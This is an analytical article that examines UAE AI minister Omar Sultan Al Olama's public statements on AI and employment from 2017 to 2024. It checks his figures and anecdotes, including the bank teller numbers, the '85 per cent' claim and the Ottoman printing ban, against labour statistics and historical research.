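# Omar Sultan Al Olama on AI, jobs and the future of work

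## 2017: a new ministry and the workforce it faced

Omar Sultan Al Olama is the United Arab Emirates' minister of state for artificial intelligence, digital economy and remote work applications. He has held the AI post since October 2017, when no other country had one. He has since spoken in interviews, on summit panels and before the Federal National Council, the UAE's advisory parliament, about whether AI destroys or creates jobs, how workers should retrain and what a government owes them. Most of the record is press reports of his remarks on stage, so often only the parts a reporter chose to include survive.

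Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced the appointment in a cabinet reshuffle. He wanted the UAE to become the "world's most prepared country" for AI, according to GovInsider's *UAE appoints Minister for Artificial Intelligence*. Al Olama was 27. He had been deputy director of future development in the Prime Minister's Office, and he ran the World Government Summit, an annual conference in Dubai. His degree is in business administration. According to the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*, he had earlier worked on the national AI strategy and UAE Centennial 2071, a long-range plan. In July 2020 the government added digital economy and remote work to his portfolio. In 2023 he became director general of the Prime Minister's Office and, according to the World Economic Forum's *Omar Sultan Al Olama*, of the Dubai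 Crown Prince's Office.

### What a minister of state for AI can decide

Al Olama's responsibilities in the cabinet, according to the UAE Government (2025), are to improve government performance by investing in AI, raise the digital economy's contribution to GDP and strengthen the country's position in remote work. A separate ministry, the Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation (MOHRE), handles labour policy, issues work permits and regulates private employers. It has an undersecretary for labour market development and regulation (Gulf News, *UAE labour market transformed by AI*).

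His influence on jobs is therefore indirect. In his foreword to the UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, he wrote that a new minister's role is to set a direction and "orchestrate the vision". Other ministries follow that direction. *Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Labour Market Operations and Services in the UAE* (2025), from the labour ministry (MOHRE), presents the ministry's own use of AI as part of the strategy, which aims for complete integration of AI into services and data analysis by 2031. He can put AI into government offices, start training programmes and argue for changes in schools, but others are responsible for setting hiring quotas and changing the rules on dismissal.

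### Who works in the UAE

The UAE had 9.4 million people in its labour force in 2024 and an unemployment rate of 1.9 per cent, according to the official labour force survey (Rasheed, *UAE among world's lowest in unemployment as labour force hits record*). Private firms employed 7.8 million people, or 85 per cent of those in work. Craft workers and machine operators made up 28 per cent, professionals and technicians 26 per cent, clerical, sales and service workers 20 per cent, and domestic and support workers 17 per cent.

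The survey no longer shows how many of these people are Emirati citizens. The 2023 edition of GLMM's *UAE*, a table from a research programme on Gulf labour markets and migration, notes that official publications stopped separating citizens from foreigners in 2020. The latest official split is from 2019, and the table's edition for that year gives it as follows.

| Employer, 2019 | Share of employed Emiratis (%) | Share of employed foreigners (%) |
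|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 40.5 | 1.9 |
| Local government | 37.7 | 4.9 |
| Shared (mixed) sector | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Private sector | 8.0 | 73.9 |
| Private households | 0.0 | 13.4 |

The table's figures imply that Emiratis were about 5 per cent of people in work, although it does not list that share. Private firms employed 8 per cent of working Emiratis, 73.9 per cent of working foreigners and 70.7 per cent of all workers, and the share can be calculated from these three percentages. The same calculation for the federal government implies that Emiratis were roughly half of its staff.

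Since then the government has pushed citizens towards private companies through a policy called Emiratisation, which combines hiring targets with support for the people hired. Its main support programme, Nafis, dates from 2021. By 2024 private firms employed 131,000 Emiratis, according to *Building on the Emiratisation success story* (2025), a PwC survey made with MOHRE, as Ibrahim (2025) reported in *Number of Emirati citizens employed in private sector reached 131,000 by 2024*. The target had been 75,000 by 2026, but 131,000 was still under 2 per cent of the 7.8 million private-sector workers. Firms that circumvent the rules face fines of Dh20,000 to Dh100,000 per case, according to Aletihad, which also cited a recruiter's survey in which 80 per cent of Emiratis still saw public employment as a better fit with their cultural values.

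*The United Arab Emirates' labour market*, an overview from the London School of Economics, finds that unemployment is much higher among Emiratis than among foreigners. Emiratis who have jobs, however, have significantly better conditions than foreign workers, mainly because so many of them work for the government.

### Two meanings of protection

Emiratis who lose a job can stay in the country and remain in a state pension system that covers citizens in public and private employment. Foreign workers have no UAE state pension, but their employers generally owe them an end-of-service payment that grows with the years worked. Their residence also usually depends on the job. When the job ends, the employer cancels the permit and the worker has a grace period to find a new basis for staying or leave. In 2017 this was normally 30 days; reforms in 2022 lengthened it, to as much as six months for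 some categories. People with long-term "golden" visas sponsor themselves, so their residence does not depend on a job.

For citizens, "protecting workers" can mean keeping them employed or supporting them until retirement. For most foreign residents, it has to mean a final payment, time to look for work, and a new employer before their permit runs out. This difference matters for Al Olama's 2023 scheme to reskill, retool or retire workers, because early retirement requires a pension.

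It also affects whether officials regard a lost job as a problem. Majed (2018), in *الذكاء الاصطناعي بدولة الإمارات العربية المتحدة*, a paper on AI in the UAE for a government economic policy department, listed a smaller foreign workforce among the benefits the country should expect. He argued that fewer migrants would correct an "imbalance" in the population and reduce the money sent abroad as remittances. The paper is an analyst's work, not a cabinet decision, though the federal government's own portal carries it. Al Olama does not make the argument in the press reports of his 2017 appearances.

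*Are Middle East workers ready for the impact of automation?*, a summary of the management consultancy McKinsey's 2018 study of six countries, predicted that expatriates were more likely than citizens to lose their jobs to automation, largely because the risk was highest for people with little education. Hertog, in *Future of migrant work in GCC*, cites the study's estimate that over 93 per cent of the labour-saving potential in the UAE lay in jobs held by expatriates. But foreigners held about 95 per cent of all jobs there, so if McKinsey was counting jobs, an even spread of risk would produce roughly the same figure.

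More recent analysis makes the separation look even weaker. Georgetown University's *AI and Opportunities for Local Talent in the Gulf* predicts that AI will affect junior and mid-level office work most. Foreigners hold most of these jobs across the Gulf, but young Emiratis and Saudis are training for them too. A programme to automate government services also affects the employers on which Emiratis depend most, and this has mattered more since the government turned to AI agents.

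### The forecasts of 2013 to 2017

Automation means that a machine or program does work a person did before. Augmentation means that AI helps a person do the same job faster or better. Displacement means that workers lose their jobs because their tasks have been automated. For example, software that approves simple licence applications automates part of a clerk's job. If it also helps the clerk with the difficult cases, it augments the clerk's work. Clerks are displaced only if the office decides it needs fewer of them. The well-known forecasts of the 2010s mostly estimated how much work machines could automate, but readers often took them for estimates of displacement.

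The most famous estimate came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, whose paper *The Future of Employment* (2013) put 47 per cent of US employment at high risk of automation, meaning an estimated probability above 70 per cent. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They trained a statistical model on those labels and on official descriptions of the dexterity, creativity and social skill each occupation demands, then applied it to 702 occupations. They gave the timescale only as "perhaps a decade or two" and did not predict how many jobs would be lost.

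Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected in 2016 that people with the same job title often do different tasks. They used an OECD survey in which individual workers reported their tasks, and found only 9 per cent of US jobs at high risk of automation. A bookkeeper who also deals with clients, for example, is harder to replace than the job title suggests.

Flood (2017) explained in *AI will have huge impact on UK economy, says PwC* that PwC also analysed the tasks that make up jobs, applying machine learning to OECD data. Its estimate was much closer to the Oxford figure. In *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017), PwC estimated that up to 30 per cent of British jobs were at high risk by the early 2030s, compared with 38 per cent in the United States, 35 per cent in Germany and 21 per cent in Japan. In Britain, the risk was 56 per cent in transport and storage but 17 per cent in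 health and social work. It was up to 46 per cent for workers with no qualifications beyond the school exams British pupils take at 16.

A blog post, *UK Economic Outlook March, 2017* (2017), compared the three American figures of 47, 38 and 9 per cent. They differ so much partly because each figure counts in full every job scored above 70 per cent and leaves out the rest, so a modest change in the model can move millions of workers across the threshold. None of the three figures allowed for cost, law or reluctance to change. *UK Economic Outlook July 2018* (2018) scaled PwC's estimates down "by a factor of two thirds" for such barriers, which brought the British figure to about 20 per cent.

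In May 2017 the World Economic Forum judged nearly half of all work activities in the UAE open to automation, Fahy reported in *Disruptive future for Mena jobs, according to WEF*. SheThePeople's *Could the youth of Middle East and North Africa transform their economies* gives the figure as 47 per cent, compared with 46 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 41 per cent in Kuwait. These are shares of work activities, not of jobs, and the UAE figure's resemblance to the Oxford number is a coincidence.

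Retellings usually dropped such distinctions. Majed wrote in 2018, without citing a source, that 47 per cent of current jobs worldwide would disappear "in the coming years" because of AI. This is very probably the Oxford estimate with its restriction to the United States, its time horizon and the word "could" left out. He also cited McKinsey's forecast that 1.9 million jobs in the UAE would give way to other jobs. That forecast concerns people changing work and gives little indication of how many would end up without any. All these estimates predate generative AI, and Frey and Osborne had treated creative work as among the hardest to automate. Al Olama later pointed to failed forecasts of mass job loss.

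### His first statements

Al Olama first spoke in public as minister within hours of taking the oath, on an energy prize panel in Abu Dhabi. The National's *Artificial intelligence can help humanity, UAE's new minister says* quotes him calling AI at the time "very narrow" and saying he did not expect the world to "see the negative any time soon". He was responding to fears about humanity's survival more than about work. His main example of what AI could do was making energy use more efficient.

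Al Olama discussed jobs in some detail on 6 December 2017, at his first media session, held at the Dubai Press Club. GESS Saudi Arabia's *UAE prepares to harness AI as it sets out road map*, a copy of the Gulf News report, says he named education and employment among his top priorities. "We will ensure people in the UAE are prepared for a change," he said of the job landscape, and he promised to raise awareness of new jobs and provide training programmes. He said that pupils were already learning to code and that the next step was to bring AI into the curriculum for higher grades. He added that young people should specialise in fields the country would need by 2071, such as 3D-printing engineering. TahawulTech's *AI minister* carries the same quotations.

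Gulf News printed these remarks alongside a claim that 85 per cent of the jobs of 2030 did not exist yet. The figure came from a report for the computer company Dell and relied on a guess by experts at a workshop, so it was no basis for choosing what to teach.

The fullest account of what Al Olama said about job loss is the Dubai government's press release, which GESS Dubai's *Artificial Intelligence Minister discusses AI and related misconception at DPC panel discussion* reproduces in rough English. He accepted that job loss was the public's main concern, but said experience showed that jobs relying on human beings grow along with technology. He also said that the country that led in AI would control the global job market.

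The appeal to experience is familiar and has considerable historical support, but it concerns total employment, which can grow even if a particular typist or driver never finds comparable work again. The remark about leadership concerns countries, and it leaves open who would get the jobs in a workforce that is 95% foreign. Al Olama spoke of "people in the UAE" without distinguishing citizens from residents. When he mentioned the country's 200 nationalities, he was arguing that they would make its data unusually valuable.

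The promise of training was just as general. Reports of the session give no number of places, budget or date. The AI strategy of October 2017, as Majed summarised it, was somewhat more specific about government employees. It called for training them in AI through courses and for using AI more in routine jobs. Al Olama later recalled, in Khaleej Times' *UAE on its way to becoming global AI leader*, that he spent his first year studying what other countries were doing and setting up programmes inside the government.

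## 2018 to 2022: new kinds of jobs, and a warning for drivers

By 2019 Al Olama was speaking about job losses more openly than in his first months as minister. On 4 September that year he gave the keynote speech at Artelligence, an AI forum in Dubai hosted by the newspaper Khaleej Times and MIT Sloan Management Review GCC. He told the audience that every era over thousands of years had "brought new type of jobs", and that the next would bring jobs "that we don't understand today". He expected the "social element" to be the main force behind them, by which he probably meant work that depends on dealing with other people, though he doesn't explain the phrase in the published quotations. He also warned that nobody's field was safe from AI, which he compared to the printing press, which the Arab world had adopted too late.

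The next day's editorial in Khaleej Times credited him with the view that job losses were imminent and that the trick was to be ready for them. "Imminent" may be the newspaper's word, since it does not appear in the quotations from the speech. But he gave a similar warning in November at an event in Dubai run by the business school IMD. IMD's *Whoever leads the AI race will lead the future, UAE minister says* (2019) quotes him as saying that if countries deployed AI only for economic gain, "hundreds-of-thousands of people are going to lose their jobs". He named no country or period. His warning was conditional and implied that governments could prevent mass job loss.

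### "Optimized" or "replaced"

His most detailed comments on jobs in these years came in December 2019, on a panel about advanced AI at SALT, an investment conference in Abu Dhabi. "Some people will be optimized by AI, and others will be replaced by it," he said, according to Arab News' *Agile workforce needed for future job market, Abu Dhabi forum told* (2019). He expected AI to have a significant effect on law, medicine and diagnostics within five years, by the end of 2024, but he did not say whether lawyers and doctors would be optimized or replaced.

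Arab News also reported him as saying that technology would improve and create jobs rather than displace employees. As in 2017, this optimism can only apply to the total number of jobs, but this time he specified who might lose theirs. He said bus and truck drivers were "under the biggest threat" and that 16 million people could lose their jobs "if autonomous trucks became mainstream tomorrow".

The 16 million cannot be a figure for the UAE, whose whole labour force is much smaller. It is probably a rounded American estimate. In *The Employment Impact of Autonomous Vehicles*, a US Commerce Department paper, Beede, Powers and Ingram (2017) counted 15.5 million Americans, about one worker in nine, in occupations that driverless vehicles could affect "to varying degrees". Only 3.8 million of them drove for a living, including taxi and ambulance drivers as well as truckers. The others, such as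 repair workers and home care aides, drive to reach their work and might find the technology helpful.

If this was his source, he presented a count of people whose work might change as a count of people who might lose their jobs, which made the threat about four times too large. He had better grounds for singling out drivers, since Beede and colleagues also thought that people who drove for a living were the most likely to lose their jobs and would find it harder than others to get new ones. Foreigners do most of this work in the UAE, and those who lost their jobs would also have to find a new employer before their residence permits ran out.

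### Bank tellers and cash machines

Al Olama supported his claim that technology creates jobs with an example economists often use. He said the United States had 485,000 bank tellers in 1985. By 2002 it had 352,000 cash machines, and the number of tellers had risen to 527,000, although many people expected it to have fallen.

His numbers for 2002 are accurate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* counts 526,750 tellers, and the Federal Reserve's *Households' Access to and Use of Electronic Banking, 1989-2007* gives the same figure of 352,000 machines. Arab News wrongly dates the launch of the machines to 1985; American banks already had 61,000 of them by then. The table adds the number of bank branches, also from the Federal Reserve, and continues to 2007, when the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* counted 607,960 tellers. The figure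 for tellers in 1985 is Al Olama's, and the last column is calculated by division.

| Year | Cash machines | Branches | Tellers | Tellers per branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 61,000 | 44,000 | 485,000 | 11.0 |
| 2002 | 352,000 | 67,000 | 526,750 | 7.9 |
| 2007 | 415,000 | 79,000 | 607,960 | 7.7 |

Between 1985 and 2002 the average US bank branch lost more than a quarter of its tellers, but the number of branches grew by half, so the total number of tellers rose by 9 per cent. Total US employment grew by more than a quarter in the same period, so tellers were a shrinking share of the workforce even as their number rose.

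The economist Bessen (2015) explained in *Toil and Technology* why the branches multiplied. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run by reducing the number of tellers the average urban branch needed from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Banks competing for customers used the savings to open more branches, 43 per cent more in urban areas. Tellers also handled less cash and spent more time getting to know customers, particularly small businesses, and selling them financial products. This change in their work is perhaps the best illustration of what Al Olama had called the "social element".

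Bessen found the same pattern in nineteenth-century weaving. Power looms removed 98 per cent of the labour in a yard of cloth, but cloth became so much cheaper that people bought far more of it, and the number of factory weavers grew. In both cases jobs survived because demand grew about as fast as the labour needed per unit fell, or faster. By Bessen's figures, urban bank branches employed 35 per cent fewer tellers each, but the number of branches rose by 43 per cent, which works out to about 7 per cent fewer urban tellers overall.

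Cash machines were only one reason for the new branches. In *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan attribute the long expansion to deregulation, which set off a wave of bank mergers in the 1980s and 1990s. Without deregulation, tellers might have lost their jobs to the same machines much earlier.

The losses came later. Narayanan and colleagues found that the number of branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000, as customers moved to mobile and online banking. There were 339,200 tellers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*. That is 44 per cent fewer than in 2007 and 30 per cent fewer than Al Olama's starting figure for 1985. The bureau expects the number to fall another 13 per cent by 2035, partly because better cash machines can issue debit cards or connect customers by video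 to a teller who serves several branches.

Much of this had happened before Al Olama told the story. Two years earlier, the American business news programme Marketplace (2017) had reported that more than 100,000 teller jobs had disappeared in a decade. Al Olama's figures stopped in 2002, 17 years before the panel, and more recent ones would have shown a fall in teller jobs.

The example still has some force, because a teller who started work in 1985 could have spent most of a career in the job before the decline set in, and for that person the predictions of the 1980s were wrong. But it is evidence of a long delay, and Al Olama used it as evidence that the jobs were safe. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, a commentary from the investment company Vanguard, suggests that the two periods differ because the cash machine automated one task within a visit to the bank, while mobile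 banking did away with most of the visits. The share of customers who mainly used a branch fell from 36 per cent in 2007 to 9 per cent in 2025.

Schickling thinks AI is still at the cash-machine stage and that fears of widespread job loss are probably overblown. He writes that, as of August 2026, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had generally grown at least as fast as in others. He makes an exception for occupations that consist of a very narrow set of activities, such as switchboard operator. Driving a bus is closer to that kind of work than a bank teller's job was, which would justify Al Olama's separate warning about drivers.

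The example also applies poorly to government offices, where many Emiratis work. A bank whose branches cost less to run can open more of them and win customers from its rivals. But a ministry that renews licences more cheaply still has about the same number to renew, so it needs fewer clerks unless it finds them other work.

### Where the 85 per cent came from

Al Olama told the SALT audience that 85 per cent of the jobs that will exist in 2030 "do not exist today". Gulf News had printed the same claim next to his remarks in 2017, but this time he made it himself. He cited the Institute for the Future, a research organisation in Palo Alto, California, which Arab News wrongly described as a Dubai think tank. The figure comes from *The next era of human|machine partnerships* (2017), a report the institute wrote for Dell.

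The estimate dates from an all-day workshop in March 2017. Those attending "estimated that around 85%" of the jobs that "today's learners" would be doing in 2030 had not been invented yet. The report does not include a calculation or define a new job. Of the 20 experts it lists, five worked for the Institute for the Future and two for Dell or its subsidiary RSA. The others included company founders, a media artist and a professor of ethics, but nobody whose listed post was in labour economics. The institute was cautious about whether the forecast would come true.

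The workshop's estimate was about people who were still learning in 2017, but Dell Technologies' *Realizing 2030* (2017), which publicized the report, applied it to all jobs in 2030. Al Olama repeated this broader version. The American broadcaster VOA stayed closer to the original, giving a figure of "up to 85 percent" for the jobs of current students, and added that an exact percentage was impossible to predict.

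The figure is not credible if it covers all jobs. Domestic and support workers, craft workers and machine operators made up 45 per cent of the UAE's workforce in 2024, and all of those occupations are old. The claim would hold in the UAE only if most of these people were in entirely new kinds of work by 2030.

The institute had compared its estimate with an older prediction that 65 per cent of schoolchildren would work in jobs that did not yet exist. Chalkbeat reported in *To back up claim that schools must change, DeVos cites made-up statistic* (2017) that this number appeared to have "no basis in fact". BBC researchers made a rough test of it by comparing past and present job titles, and found that at most a third of today's jobs were new. Davidson (2017), in *65% of Future Jobs Haven't Been Invented Yet?*, objected that titles are a poor guide because nearly every job has changed in some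 way, even if its name has not. Her objection is fair, but it weakens the case for the statistic, because the share can be almost anything if a changed job counts as a new one.

### Schools, programming and foreign specialists

Al Olama used the 85 per cent claim as a reason to change how schools teach. At SALT he called for less memorising and a more "agile" education. He had said at the IMD event that the UAE was already bringing AI into the curriculum and training teachers for it. The country had also started a scheme to train 100 government officials in AI so that they would understand what they were regulating.

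At the end of December 2020, Al Olama spoke by video to about 1,650 Emirati school and university students, parents and young job seekers in a session called "Will artificial intelligence take your jobs?". The labour ministry, MOHRE, organised it as part of a series encouraging citizens to consider private-sector jobs. He told them that demand for traditional jobs had fallen significantly compared with demand for jobs that rely on AI and other new technology, and that they should review their plans and keep learning. He recommended learning AI and programming skills, and named four universities in the country that could develop specialised courses, including the new Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. MOHRE's summary of the session contains no direct answer to the question in the title.

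This was reasonable advice for a student in 2020, two years before ChatGPT could write code on request. It was little help to the drivers he had warned about a year earlier, who were mostly foreign, already in work and unlikely to enrol in an AI degree. Another reason to doubt relying on schools, according to Bessen, is that new technical skills change quickly and people learn many of them on the job. Most design schools were still teaching print design when employers wanted web and mobile designers, so the best designers taught themselves while the typical designer's pay stagnated for 30 years.

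The other remedy was to bring in people who already had the skills. At SALT, Al Olama called AI specialists "digital nomads", well-paid people who could work from anywhere. He said a country that wanted them had to offer a good standard of living, easy mobility, the right infrastructure, freedom to work and access to policymakers. He thought the UAE did this well, and cited a report by the World Bank and LinkedIn that ranked it first for net inflow of AI talent. These arrivals can help companies grow and hire, but the ranking measures migration, not whether residents who lose their jobs find new ones.

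Two measures in 2021 followed the same thinking. In March the cabinet approved a one-year visa for people who live in the UAE while working remotely for an employer abroad, so holders do not need a local job to stay. In July the government launched the National Program for Coders, which aimed to train and attract 100,000 programmers within five years. Both fell within Al Olama's portfolio, but that alone does not show how much of either was his own work, since Sheikh Mohammed announced them.

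## 2023 and 2024: generative AI and a plan to reskill, retool and retire

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, came into wide use after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It could do some creative and office work, so drivers were no longer the obvious example of workers at risk, and Al Olama increasingly spoke to journalists and office staff who were worried about their own jobs.

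He gave his bluntest answer at a conference on generative AI in Dubai on 11 October 2023. Adapting an old joke about the difference between "complete" and "finished", he said that people who adopted AI would be complete, those who did not would be finished, and those who rejected it altogether would be "completely finished", according to Khaleej Times' *Will AI replace jobs?* (2023).

In 2019 he had said that AI would optimize some people and replace others, but he did not explain what would decide who was replaced. He now said that it depended on the individual's attitude. That is fair advice for a lawyer or a designer, whose work AI can speed up, but it is little use to a bus driver, who could lose the job to a driverless bus even after using a chatbot every day.

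### Companies with 12 employees

Al Olama told the same audience that big companies had thousands of employees a century ago, but now there were "firms with 12 employees worth $50-100 billion". He said technology let people create more "with a lot less human resources", and he thought this would give everyone a chance to create something meaningful.

Khaleej Times quotes no example from him, and the famous cases were much smaller. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012, and WhatsApp had about 55 when Facebook agreed to pay $19 billion for it in 2014. Still, he was right that a few people can now build a product that hundreds of millions use.

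However, the example supports pessimism about jobs. If a company needs 12 people where an older one needed 12,000, it takes 1,000 such companies to employ the same number. The UAE would need 650,000 of them to employ its private-sector workforce. Customers and owners may spend their savings and profits on things that other people make, which is how higher productivity has often supported employment, but Al Olama did not argue this. He offered his listeners the chance to become founders, though most employees never start a company.

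He gave a better example in the same speech when he said technology had created many jobs over two decades, including some "we don't necessarily need", such as social media influencers. Nobody planned that occupation or trained people for it, so it fits his 2019 prediction of jobs "that we don't understand today". The example is also a reason to doubt that a government can retrain people for such jobs in advance, as he proposed a week later.

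### The three Rs

On 18 October 2023, at the closing session of a World Economic Forum meeting in Dubai, Al Olama announced a scheme for workers affected by AI. The table is based on his remarks as quoted in Salim's *UAE jobs* (2023) and Communicate's *UAE AI Minister Announces Reskilling Initiative to Boost Job Security*.

| Part | Who it was for | What they would get |
|---|---|---|
| Reskill | People in a class of job that AI will displace completely | A government programme to train them for a class of job that AI will not displace |
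| Retool | People whose work AI will augment | Help in learning to use AI tools |
| Retire | People a year or two from retirement with no interest in retooling | The option of retiring early |

The Arabic newspaper Al Khaleej reported this as the launch of an initiative, but Salim noted it was unclear when or how the government would carry it out. None of the three reports gives a budget, a number of places, eligibility rules or the name of the body in charge. Salim wrote of "UAE employees", which could include foreigners, although they have no state pension to retire on. It is also unclear who would support people while they retrained, or whether private employers would have to take part.

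Reskilling is the hardest part to deliver, because the government would have to predict which jobs AI will displace completely and which it will not affect. Al Olama's own advice shows how difficult this is. In 2020 he advised students to learn programming, and within two years a chatbot could do some programming tasks.

The scheme also has a gap, because occupations often shrink without disappearing, as American bank tellers did after 2007. Suppose AI lets three clerks do the work of five. The job of clerk still exists, so AI hasn't completely displaced clerks as a class, and all five may have learned the tools. The two who lose their jobs don't clearly qualify for any part of the scheme unless they are close to retirement.

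Early retirement is simpler, but it would apply to few people. If careers last 30 years and workers are spread evenly across them, about one in 15 is within two years of retirement.

Al Olama explained the thinking behind the scheme on 28 November 2023 at the Fortune Global Forum, a business conference in Abu Dhabi. He said that with the three Rs "people feel like they have a choice", and that they can take part in the change or watch it from the sidelines (Hetzner, 2023, *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*). Older workers have the most choice, because they can learn the tools or leave. People whose jobs have gone can accept retraining or turn it down, but they cannot keep their old jobs. Foreign workers who refuse retraining may have to leave the country.

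### The calligraphers and the sultan

At the same forum he told a story about calligraphers who feared losing work to the printing press and succeeded in resisting it. He had used part of the story in his 2019 Artelligence speech, when he blamed the decline of Arab civilisation on a 200-year ban on the press. Khaleej Times did not mention the calligraphers in its report of that speech.

In the 2023 version, the first objection came from calligraphers, who told the sultan that they would lose their work and asked him to protect them. Religious scholars warned that people would print fake Qurans, and the sultan's advisers suggested banning the printing press and watching what it did to other societies. Hetzner dates the ban to 1515, under Selim I of the Ottoman Empire. Al Olama concluded that "we overregulated a technology" and that governments should not repeat the mistake with AI.

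Historians have found no such ban. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traced the claim to a rumour that began in Europe. Blair (2023), in a *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*, explains that Schwartz looked for four supposed bans and found only two decrees, both of which favoured the book trade. In 1588 Murad III ordered that nobody should prevent European merchants from selling Arabic books, and in 1727 Ahmed III allowed İbrahim Müteferrika to print in Istanbul.

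The rumour goes back to André Thevet, a French traveller who knew no Arabic. He wrote in 1584, without offering evidence, that two sultans had forbidden printed books on pain of death. In the late eighteenth century an official at the French royal library mentioned an ordinance of 1515, but the manuscript he cited is unknown.

Sabev (2025), in *The Müteferrika Press*, agrees that the archives contain no evidence of the ban, and describes Hebrew presses in the empire from the late fifteenth century, followed by Armenian and Greek ones. But there were restrictions on printing. A French naturalist who stayed in Istanbul in the 1540s wrote that Jewish printers there could not use Arabic type, and a book collector gave the same account in 1634. Al Olama was therefore wrong that the Middle East banned the press, though Muslims in the empire had no press of their own until the 1720s.

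The evidence about the calligraphers is late and second-hand. Two seventeenth-century European visitors, Paul Rycaut and Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, thought that concern for copyists' livelihoods had kept printing out, and Marsigli added that no law prohibited it. According to an account from 1747, scribes and scholars defeated a plan for a press sometime between 1648 and 1687. None of these accounts concerns Selim I, who died in 1520. Sabev also cites the manuscript expert Jan Just Witkam, who calls the usual explanations "stories" and finds them unconvincing.

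Lack of demand may have mattered as much. In the 1670s the French scholar Antoine Galland saw an Istanbul bookseller struggling to sell a printed edition of Avicenna's medical textbook, although it cost far less than a manuscript. An eighteenth-century inventory in Florence still listed 810 unsold copies. Permission to print also changed little at first. In *The Arabic Print Revolution*, Ayalon dates the real beginning of printing in the empire's Turkish- and Arabic-speaking regions to the nineteenth century, decades after Müteferrika received his licence.

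In *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (2010), the economists Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin do hold rulers responsible for the delay, but they argue that the reason was printing's threat to the religious authorities on whom the sultans' legitimacy depended. If so, the sultans were protecting their own power more than the calligraphers' jobs.

Many calligraphers benefited from the arrival of printing. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, judges their fear of losing work "largely unfounded". The trade in handwritten books continued into the twentieth century, and type-makers needed calligraphers to draw their models. From 1831, lithography, which prints from handwriting transferred to stone, gave work to many more. This is close to what Al Olama means by retooling, and would have supported his case better than the ban does. However,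 Başaran identifies many of these calligraphers by the names they left in printed books, which misses copyists who gave up the trade.

Even if Al Olama's version were accurate, it would only be an argument against banning a technology to save jobs. Severance pay, longer notice and paid retraining let an employer adopt AI while sharing the cost with the workers who lose by it. His own three Rs are protections of this kind. The story even supports them. If frightened calligraphers really could persuade a ruler to stop the press, a government that wants AI would be wise to offer workers with similar fears something in return.

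### Journalists and painters

Al Olama spoke twice in these years at the Arab Media Forum in Dubai. In September 2023 he said he did not expect AI to replace journalists "in the foreseeable future", because people can constantly judge right from wrong and adapt to new situations. He also said AI raised most people's productivity by about 50 per cent, according to Dubai Media Office's *Omar Sultan Al Olama urges media to harness the potential*, which gives no source for the figure. If the figure is right, a newsroom could publish the same amount with a third fewer people, so journalists' jobs would depend on whether newsrooms chose to publish more.

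On 29 May 2024 he went further and said that anyone who adopts AI tools at work "will not lose the job", as quoted in The National's *Emirati minister says rise of AI can create media jobs*. This has held in some cases. The Associated Press, an American news agency, began automating its reports on company profits in 2014 so that its journalists could do more in-depth work. But that was the agency's decision, and another employer with the same software could have cut staff, however keen those employees were to use it.

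Ibrahim (2024), in *Al Olama highlights AI's job creation potential at Arab Media Forum*, reported Al Olama saying at the same event that AI might displace workers, but those who adapted would find new opportunities. This is a weaker version of the promise, because a new opportunity can be a different job with lower pay. He also praised One Million Prompters, a Dubai scheme to train a million people over three years to write instructions for AI systems.

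He supported his optimism with an example from painting. According to Dubai Media Office's *Session of Omar Al Olama at AMF*, he said that artists some 600 years ago depended on expensive colours such as gold and red, and that the number of artists grew after oils and natural substances made painting much cheaper. As in his cash-machine example, the reasoning is that lower costs bring more customers, but the comparison is weaker because cheap paint only reduced the price of materials and left all the painting to the artist, whereas an image generator does the painting itself.

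### The 40 per cent forecast

The Federal National Council debated the government's AI policy on 4 December 2024. Al Olama told members that society had to stop fearing AI, which "contributes to expanding job opportunities". He said many reports in 2017 had predicted that 40 per cent of jobs would disappear by 2025, "but we did not see any of that happen". Many people had become more productive instead, he said, according to Khaleej Times.

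None of the well-known forecasts of the time matches this description. PwC's 2017 estimate of 38 per cent for the United States is close in size, but it measured jobs at high risk by the early 2030s. The Oxford figure of 47 per cent had no fixed date. The research company Forrester's forecast for 2025, *Robots, AI Will Replace 7% Of US Jobs By 2025*, was far milder: automation would replace 16 per cent of American jobs and create the equivalent of 9 per cent. In 2018 the World Economic Forum expected machines to perform more than half of workplace tasks by 2025, but this was a forecast about tasks rather than jobs, and the Forum expected new jobs to outnumber lost ones.

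News reports in 2024 carried an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI would affect almost 40 per cent of jobs worldwide, including jobs it would improve. Al Olama may have combined several numbers from memory.

He remembered the mood of the period correctly. Fortune (2018) noted that most studies before 2018 predicted that automation would destroy more jobs than it created. He was also right that nothing like a 40 per cent loss had occurred, least of all in the UAE, where unemployment was 1.9 per cent in 2024. But a forecast for the early 2030s could not be proved wrong in 2024, when ChatGPT was only two years old. Forrester's *Robots Won't Steal All The Jobs* had observed that "the scariest numbers have the least specific timeframes", which makes them hard to disprove and hard to use.

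### Early retirement, still under consideration

Al Olama then returned to the retirement option, which the government was still only considering almost 14 months after he had announced it. For employees a year or two from retirement whose jobs AI could do, he told the council, "we can consider early retirement".

The terms had changed as well. In October 2023 the offer was for people with no interest in learning new tools, but in December 2024 it was for people whose jobs AI could do, which an employer is more likely to decide than the worker. Khaleej Times now described it as a benefit for Emiratis.

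He also announced plans for a fund and said several initiatives would follow soon. Khaleej Times said the fund was for Emiratis in the AI industry or in jobs that could benefit from AI, whereas Middle East AI News (2024) mentioned only those working in the industry. An Emirati clerk, for example, might qualify under the first description but not the second. Neither report gives the fund's size or launch date.

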